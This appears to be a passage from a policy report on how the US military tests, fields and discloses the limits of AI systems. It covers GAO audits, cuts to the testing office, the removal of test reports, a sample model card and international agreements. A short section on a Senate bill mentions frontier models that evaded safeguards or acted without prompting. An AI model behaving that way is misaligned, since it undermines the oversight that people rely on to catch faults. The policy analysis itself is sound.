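Officials can also choose limited fielding or staged release instead of full approval or refusal. Limited fielding works when users can recognise the conditions in which the system fails, as with a drone that does badly in rain, but works poorly when they can't, as when a model misses one type of launcher. Staged release suits rare faults that users would notice and could recover from.

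A waiver lets a programme skip a requirement, usually because the need is urgent. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

An official has to weigh the lives lost by waiting against the lives that more testing would save. Suppose the drone would save two soldiers' lives a month once every unit had it, but has a 10% chance of a serious fault that would cause 50 deaths before anyone traced it. Two more months of tests would have an 80% chance of finding the fault, and the developers could then fix it at once. Waiting would lose four lives, and the tests would save an expected 0.10 × 0.80 × 50 = 4, so the two choices are equal. If the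 chance of a fault were 20%, the tests would save an expected eight lives and the official should wait. If it were 5%, they would save two and the official should field the drone now.

Giving the drone to a tenth of the units during the tests would provide some of the benefit early and expose far fewer soldiers to the fault. In missile warning, a fault could do so much harm that a two-month delay would nearly always be worth it.

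### Routes with different testing rules

The US Defense Department buys weapons and software by several routes, and the testing rules differ between them. The table draws on GAO's December 2025 review of the department's test policies and on Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

| Route | Used for | What the testing rules require |
|---|---|---|
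| Major capability | Large weapon programmes | The director approves the plan and reports before full production; no general duty to test in repeated cycles |
| Middle tier | Rapid prototypes and rapid fielding | Developmental testers help to shape the buying strategy; the route is outside the director's formal mandate |
| Software | Programmes that consist mainly of software | A test strategy with repeated cycles of testing, and a written agreement on users' involvement |
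| Urgent capability | Immediate needs in the field | Tests should generally collect users' feedback |

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well the software route suits AI. They imagined AI software that combines pictures, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and that runs on poorly connected computers near the front. They followed it through the planning stage and noted what the rules required the programme's staff to write down or decide. As a control, they did the same for ordinary flight-planning software.

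They rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting program, they rated only the guidance on testing as explicit. The guidance on data, cybersecurity and version tracing, management after fielding, and human oversight was partial. For example, no rule clearly states how far performance must fall before the program has to retrain the model or seek new approval, so staff could treat a new model as an ordinary software update. The existing rules were generally adequate for the flight planner.

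Even the good rating for testing depends on advice from CDAO, the department's AI office, that is not in the route's core rules. A programme office that overlooked this advice might test the AI as if it always gave the same output for the same input. Lugo and Davis suggest a separate branch of the software route for AI that would require plans for data, retraining and returning to an earlier version.

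The ratings are one analyst's judgments about an imaginary programme, so they show where the rules are vague, not how often real programmes go wrong. The list of principal documents also leaves out the department's 2024 manual, whose rules on retraining and human-machine teams might have improved two of the partial ratings.

### Why access comes before testing

Whatever the route, testers can do little without access to the model and its data. In the drone example, the army needs a copy of the model to run on its own computers so that it doesn't have to send the contractor its independent test set. It also needs the training pictures to check for leakage, notice of each update so that it can repeat the tests, and logs from drones in the field. The army should ask for all this before signing the contract, while other companies are still competing for the work.

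Air Force testers told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor sometimes took an extra year of negotiation. Officials in nearly half the programmes GAO asked had not sought testers' input when writing their acquisition strategies, so perhaps nobody raised the problem in time.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviews 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a planning tool quickly through an existing contract, but that contract's terms did not let the agency require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Project Maven's officials said their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors to account. They are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

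Maven's informal start, which the National Academies praised, also left the government with little recourse when a vendor delivered poor work. Maven later gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before making a larger commitment. This approach keeps much of the speed and gives the government more leverage.

Price can also change the decision. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year. GAO reports that the licenses would have cost more than $500 million a year. A test that measured only how many more targets the software found would not have been enough for the Army to judge whether it was worth that price.

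### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026) argued for moving faster in its January 2026 AI strategy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. CDAO must measure how fast the strategy's leading projects deploy AI and report the figures every month. According to GAO, the strategy also calls for metrics of AI's effect on missions.

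Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department would now treat as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A new team can waive requirements not set by statute. It cannot waive the law on major programmes, but much of the guidance on testing AI, including the 2024 manual, is departmental policy.

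The argument for speed is that delay also leads to deaths. Defense News reports that Hegseth told an audience in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A language model can be out of date within months, yet GAO reports that the average major programme is expected to take about 12 years to deliver its first usable capability, up from ten in 2019.

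Some of the strategy's measures could speed up fielding without reducing the evidence. One encourages offices to accept one another's security approvals instead of repeating the work, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Department of War also ordered the services to deliver catalogues of their data within 30 days, which could help testers find realistic test material.

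Whether 30 days is long enough depends on the test. Automated tests can finish within a day, but having two officers each grade 500 plans, at 20 minutes a plan, would take nearly the whole period. An experiment with trained crews would probably take longer to arrange. The target is therefore feasible for a writing aid if the department has its contracts, test sets and software ready before the release. For a model that helps to choose targets, keeping the tested version in service during trials of the new one would be safer.

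### Does testing cause the delay?

Programmes often blame problems found in testing for their delays. GAO argues that the tests usually reveal problems that began when officials approved a programme on optimistic assumptions about cost and performance. In November 2025, when Hegseth ordered a reduction in test oversight, the department and the Navy complained in written comments that GAO's draft had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to blame testing, and clarified its report.

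The way the services organise testing wastes some time. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had traditionally not shared their findings until they had a signed final report, so developers started repairs late. Navy testers said that many programmes put off testing while they dealt with other problems.

For comparison, GAO looked at leading companies, which test in repeated cycles, involve testers early, ask users for feedback throughout, and use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a product. GAO found no evidence that the eight weapon programmes it examined had used these practices in their testing. It made 13 recommendations. The department accepted seven fully and five partly, and rejected one.

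The comparison supports testing earlier and more often to save time, and does not support testing less. But it does not show how much time the department would save. The department asked for an estimate of costs and savings, and GAO did not provide one. Companies can also learn from customers who use their products every day, while an army may go years without facing its enemy.

### Cuts to the testing office

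In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. GAO gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
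| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Defense News gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorised posts, so the table may omit some that the reorganisation abolished. The office lost two directorates, one of which handled policy and emerging technologies. Cyber recovered almost all its posts, but land warfare still had only about a quarter of its original number.

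The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 after four years of little change. Staff cuts do not explain all of the fall, because some programmes had finished testing, others had ended or merged, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some others. Even with the shorter list, the office had nearly four programmes per authorised post by January 2026, compared with about two before the cuts if the staffing figure of 126 is right.

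Coverage is especially low for programmes on the fast middle-tier route. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 active programmes, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. Its staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests, and that staff now had to oversee programmes outside their expertise. Defense News mentions gaps in electronic warfare.

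Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. That is more than $3 million for each of the 96 posts cut, so most of the saving presumably has to come from contractor support. The cuts also caused delays. According to GAO, stopping work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". GAO agrees that it raises the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults, but has not identified a case of this. That is weak reassurance, because the cuts are recent and an office that examines fewer weapons will document fewer faults.

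### Oversight of responsible AI

CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, is also short of staff. Citing GAO's October 2026 audit, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. Of the 64 lines of work in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026.

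The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing gap.

GAO also asked ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

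- Six respondents said that their offices had identified the project's operational risks, and four said that they had not.
- Seven said that somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

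Ten projects out of at least 378 are too few to show how common these gaps are. The survey also ended in August 2025, so it could not measure the effects of the 2026 strategy. The answers on monitoring are still a concern, because early fielding is much safer when somebody is watching for faults. An Air Force respondent said vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency, and a Marine Corps respondent said the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems.

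Congress has ordered a more uniform approach. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the department to create, by 1 June 2026, a CDAO-led team to oversee the assessment of AI models. The team has until 1 June 2027 to produce a department-wide assessment framework, including standards for performance and testing. Assessments of major AI systems are due by 1 January 2028. Under the 30-day target, a model released in December 2026 should reach users about five months before the framework is due. CDAO already struggles to staff its existing programme, and GAO found in 2023 that the department could not fully identify the people and posts in its AI workforce.

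### Britain and legal weapons reviews

Britain puts more of its AI rules in one place. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, covers AI from planning and testing to use and disposal. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. This makes it clearer who must accept a risk, but projects still set their own numerical pass marks.

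A legal weapons review is a separate check. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party, and its military lawyers carry out the reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

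To judge whether a missile with the drone's vehicle-finder could distinguish army trucks from ambulances, the lawyers would need testers to measure separate error rates for each, using the version that commanders plan to use in the places where they plan to use it. Software that only recommends targets may not get this legal review if lawyers do not class it as a weapon or a means or method of warfare, even though its errors could also lead to a strike on an ambulance.

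## Telling users, legislators and other states about limits

Lawyers who review a weapon can ask testers for the error rates they need. Most other people who depend on a military AI system never meet the testers and learn about its limits only from the documents they receive, each of which leaves out some of the test results.

| Audience | Where the result appears | What is often missing | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
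| Operator | Training, a quick-reference card, warnings on the screen | How many trials support each figure | Nobody can study statistics during a mission |
| Commander or buyer | Test report, its summary, a model card | Untested conditions; the contractor's training data | Summaries favour averages; contractors guard their data |
| Legislature and public | The testing office's annual report | Error rates for each condition | Secrecy, and sometimes embarrassment |
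| Other states | Declarations and published policies | Nearly all results | An enemy could use them |

Operators need to know about a limit when it applies. If a model misses four in ten vehicles in rain, an on-screen warning saying so when it rains will probably help them more than a paragraph in a manual. Commanders need the same information a day earlier, while they can still change the plan.

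### A model card for the drone

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it did in tests and where it should not be used. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card for the drone's vehicle-finder might look like this, with hypothetical figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Vehicle-finder 3.2, alarm threshold 0.5 |
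| Use | Marks vehicles for an operator to check; not for guiding a weapon |
| Operating envelope | Daylight, 100–600 metres up, grass and dry forest; reduced performance in rain |
| Never tested | Snow, fog, night, rain over forest, missile launchers, inflatable decoys |
| Known faults | Marks burnt-out trucks as working ones; misses vehicles half inside barns |
| Tested by | The army's test agency, on pictures withheld from the contractor |
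| Expires | 30 June 2027, or earlier if anyone retrains the model, changes the camera or moves the drone to a new region |

| Condition | Vehicles in the test | Found in one pass | 95% range for the true rate | False alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, dry | 600 | 97% | 95–98% | 36 |
| Forest, dry | 200 | 80% | 74–85% | 108 |
| Open ground, dry, vehicle under a net | 40 | 55% | 40–69% | 36 |
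| Open ground, rain | 50 | 60% | 46–72% | 180 |

Suppose a commander has seen only the contractor's leaflet, which says the drone found 89% of the 890 vehicles overall. The commander plans to leave a road across open ground unguarded if the drone reports it empty. Intelligence officers put the chance of an enemy truck on the road at 30%. If the drone finds 89% of trucks and the operator rejects every false alarm, that chance falls below 5% when the drone reports the road empty.

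But rain is forecast, and the drone misses 40% of vehicles in rain. If it reports no vehicles, the chance that a truck is there is 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15%. That chance would be nearly 19% if the true detection rate were at the bottom of its range. A commander who had read the card might keep a few soldiers on the road that afternoon. The commander might also assign a second operator, because checking 180 false alarms an hour at ten seconds each takes 30 minutes. If the unit were moving to snowy mountains, the commander would ask for a trial there first, or tell operators to watch the video without relying on the model's marks.

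The expiry date is somebody's judgment of how quickly the enemy, the equipment and the model will change, not a test result, and it is there so that someone reviews the evidence again. The test agency should fill in the card, since a contractor would have good reason to print only the 89%. Even a card filled in honestly omits conditions nobody thought of, such as a wet lens.

A buyer who does not know that a product contains AI will not ask for a card. CNAS recommends that contracts require suppliers to identify which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new testing or maintenance problems, so that users and testers do not face "hidden AI".

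A data card does the same for a dataset. It records where, when and with what sensors people collected the data, who labelled them, how many labels were wrong in a check, and what is missing. If the drone's data card shows that every training picture came from two summer exercises, a reader can expect the drone to have trouble in snow before anyone has tested it there. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires something close to this. A programme's data plan must document each dataset's preparation, quality, suitability and limitations, though somebody still has to turn that documentation into a page that a unit will read.

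### The removal of the American test reports

Legislators and the public learn about the limits of American weapons largely from the annual report of DOT&E, the operational testing office. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a non-profit watchdog. The latest, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), had been public for only a few months. The office's list of the programmes it oversees also became harder to reach. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal.

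The reports are now on a restricted network that requires a Common Access Card, the identity card of military staff and some contractors. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

Two laws bear on the removal, but neither settles the matter. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 139*, a director who sends Congress a classified or controlled report must also send a version that needs no safeguarding. The section does not mention the public, although an uncontrolled version would have little purpose if only Congress could read it. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 122a* requires the department to post reports to Congress on a public website "to the maximum extent practicable", but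 exempts information that the Secretary of Defense determines should stay private in the interest of national security.

POGO concludes that the removal appears to violate federal law. This may be right, depending on whether Hegseth made such a determination and whether it could reasonably cover every report since 2000. Congress did not require reports to be posted online until 2013, so that requirement may not apply to the oldest ones.

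In a letter of 12 August, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the department had given no clear justification for withholding unclassified documents. They wrote that public reports help ensure that the services fix critical faults before those faults kill or injure troops. They asked the department to restore the reports at once and to explain by 26 August what analysis the decision was based on. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that access to the collection still required a card on 31 August.

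POGO found on 17 August that anyone with the exact addresses could still open many of the removed files, and it has published its own copies. Access to new reports matters more, but a defence official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether they would be public. The next report is due by 31 January 2027.

The department had tried a milder restriction in 2021, when it planned separate public and controlled editions of the annual report, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021). The public edition left out how many F-35 fighters were ready to fly missions. It mentioned faults that needed software changes, but only the controlled edition specified that they affected communication and navigation, cybersecurity and targeting. After pressure from Congress, the office promised to return to a single detailed public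 report, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon says it will reopen weapons testing reports to public*. In December 2022, Congress also added the legal requirement for a version free of any controls.

### A Senate bill on suppliers of frontier AI

Annual reports on weapons would in any case reveal little about the commercial language models that the department now uses. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would make large AI suppliers report to the department. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main terms:

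- It covers companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to further conditions.
- They must describe their security measures, who has access to their models' internal numbers, and past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting.
- They must certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete.
- They must report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery.
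- They must report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material.

The reports on behaviour could help testers. If a supplier has seen its model evade a safeguard, testers can try to reproduce the behaviour in a military setting. But most of the bill concerns spies and theft, and the terms Vincent describes do not include error rates on military tasks. Reports could also be delayed, because the seven-day limit starts only when the problem is found to be material. The information would go to the department, so the public would learn little from it directly.

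*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a House proposal for a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents within the Department of Defense, with protection for people who disclose them. The proposal was part of the draft annual defence policy bill. The House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the two chambers had not agreed on a final text by 18 September, POGO reports.

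### Whether disclosure helps the enemy

The drone's card illustrates the case for secrecy. An enemy who read it would move trucks under nets in the rain, and would try snow as well. Anyone can guess that cameras do badly in rain, but a measured miss rate of 40% would be much more useful to an enemy than that guess. The department's point about AI also has some force. Searching 25 years of reports for scattered clues once took a team of analysts months, and a language model can now do much of it in hours.

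The argument is weaker for reports that are already public. Foreign intelligence services have had years to download them, so removing the links mainly hinders reporters, researchers and voters. Old reports can still describe weapons in service, but any enemy who cares about those weapons probably already has the reports.

Governments can protect the dangerous details in new reports without hiding everything. One way is to put them in a classified annex, so that legislators get the full results and the public gets a summary. US law already allows this, but the summary can become too short to be useful, as in the F-35 example. Legislators who have read the annex also cannot quote it in a public debate.

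Another option is to publish methods without results. The department's testing manual for AI is cleared for public release, so outside experts can read how American testers are supposed to work and criticise the method, but they cannot learn from it whether any system passed. Governments sometimes withdraw this sort of information. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department deleted the details of an agreement to test models from Google, xAI and Microsoft for security flaws, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

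Delayed publication suits faults that developers can fix. Once a retrained model can detect trucks under camouflage nets, publishing the old model's miss rate does little harm. The delay could be a few months for software, but decades for a weakness built into an aircraft. Someone outside the programme should set the publication date, because the programme's managers will seldom think it is time to publish.

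A test report could sensibly put facts an enemy could act on in a restricted annex and the rest in a public version. Miss rates for each kind of camouflage belong in the annex, because they could help an enemy hide vehicles. The public version could state how many trials the testers ran, whether they were independent of the developer, whether they judged the system effective, and whether the fielded version is the one they tested. These facts would be of little use to an enemy, and they are most of what a legislator needs to decide whether to keep funding the system.

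### What states have promised each other

A state may want even its rivals to know some of its systems' limits. If a navy's uncrewed boats tend to misread a close approach as an attack, telling other navies to keep their distance could prevent a battle. International texts on military AI rarely go into this kind of detail.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states agree that military AI should have well-defined uses and be rigorously tested within those uses throughout its life. They also agree that states should check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning, and that people who use the systems or approve their use should have enough training to understand their limits.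 This matches good testing practice, but the declaration is not legally binding, sets no metrics or pass marks, and does not require anyone to report results.

The separate Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have also produced texts. The United States and China both supported the first, a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. The second, agreed in Seoul in 2024, includes test protocols, validation and continuous monitoring among the measures that states should discuss. China did not endorse it. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the text, and the United States and China did not.

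NATO has gone further because its members expect to fight together. Its 2021 principles call for testing AI within defined uses throughout the system's life, and NATO later set up a review board to work on a certification standard. Its revised AI strategy of 2024 calls for an alliance-wide testing network that draws partly on test centres in member countries. In principle, Norway could test the drone in snow and Spain in dust, and each could use the other's results. But a shared test set would leak faster than a national one, so it would need new pictures more often.

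Chinese military writers describe difficulties that American testers would recognise. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET, reviews 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2017 to 2022. Their writers worried about shortages of good military data, immature testing and standards, and whether commanders could trust the systems. The articles are useful because they were written for Chinese readers rather than foreign ones. However, they predate the current generation of language models, and researchers anywhere may stress problems they hope to be funded to solve.

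### Sharing procedures and checking claims

Rivals could safely share some test procedures, and the best candidates are those for systems whose failure would endanger both sides. The United States and China would each be safer if the other had a good method for checking that simulated missiles cannot appear on a live warning screen. But sharing a method for testing whether a targeting model can detect camouflaged targets would help the other side build a better weapon.

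Rival states have worked together on measurement before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites to compare ways of measuring the size of an underground explosion, which helped both governments accept limits they could verify. But distant instruments can record an explosion because it shakes the ground, and they have no similar way to detect a model's error rate.

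A state might claim that it tested its warning software on a million harmless events. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the test report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and release the report years later. This would prove that the report had not changed since the state published the fingerprint, but not that the report was true. Inspectors could instead bring their own test cases and watch the software process them on a sealed computer. They would still need to confirm that this was the version in service, and few armed forces would let a rival examine a live warning system. Disclosing the test score might also reveal a weakness in the system.

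Outsiders can check claims about institutions more easily than claims about performance. They can see whether a state has a testing office, whether the law protects the office's independence, and whether the office ever reports failures. The American annual reports were unusually good evidence of this kind because they included many bad test results, which a government would be unlikely to invent.
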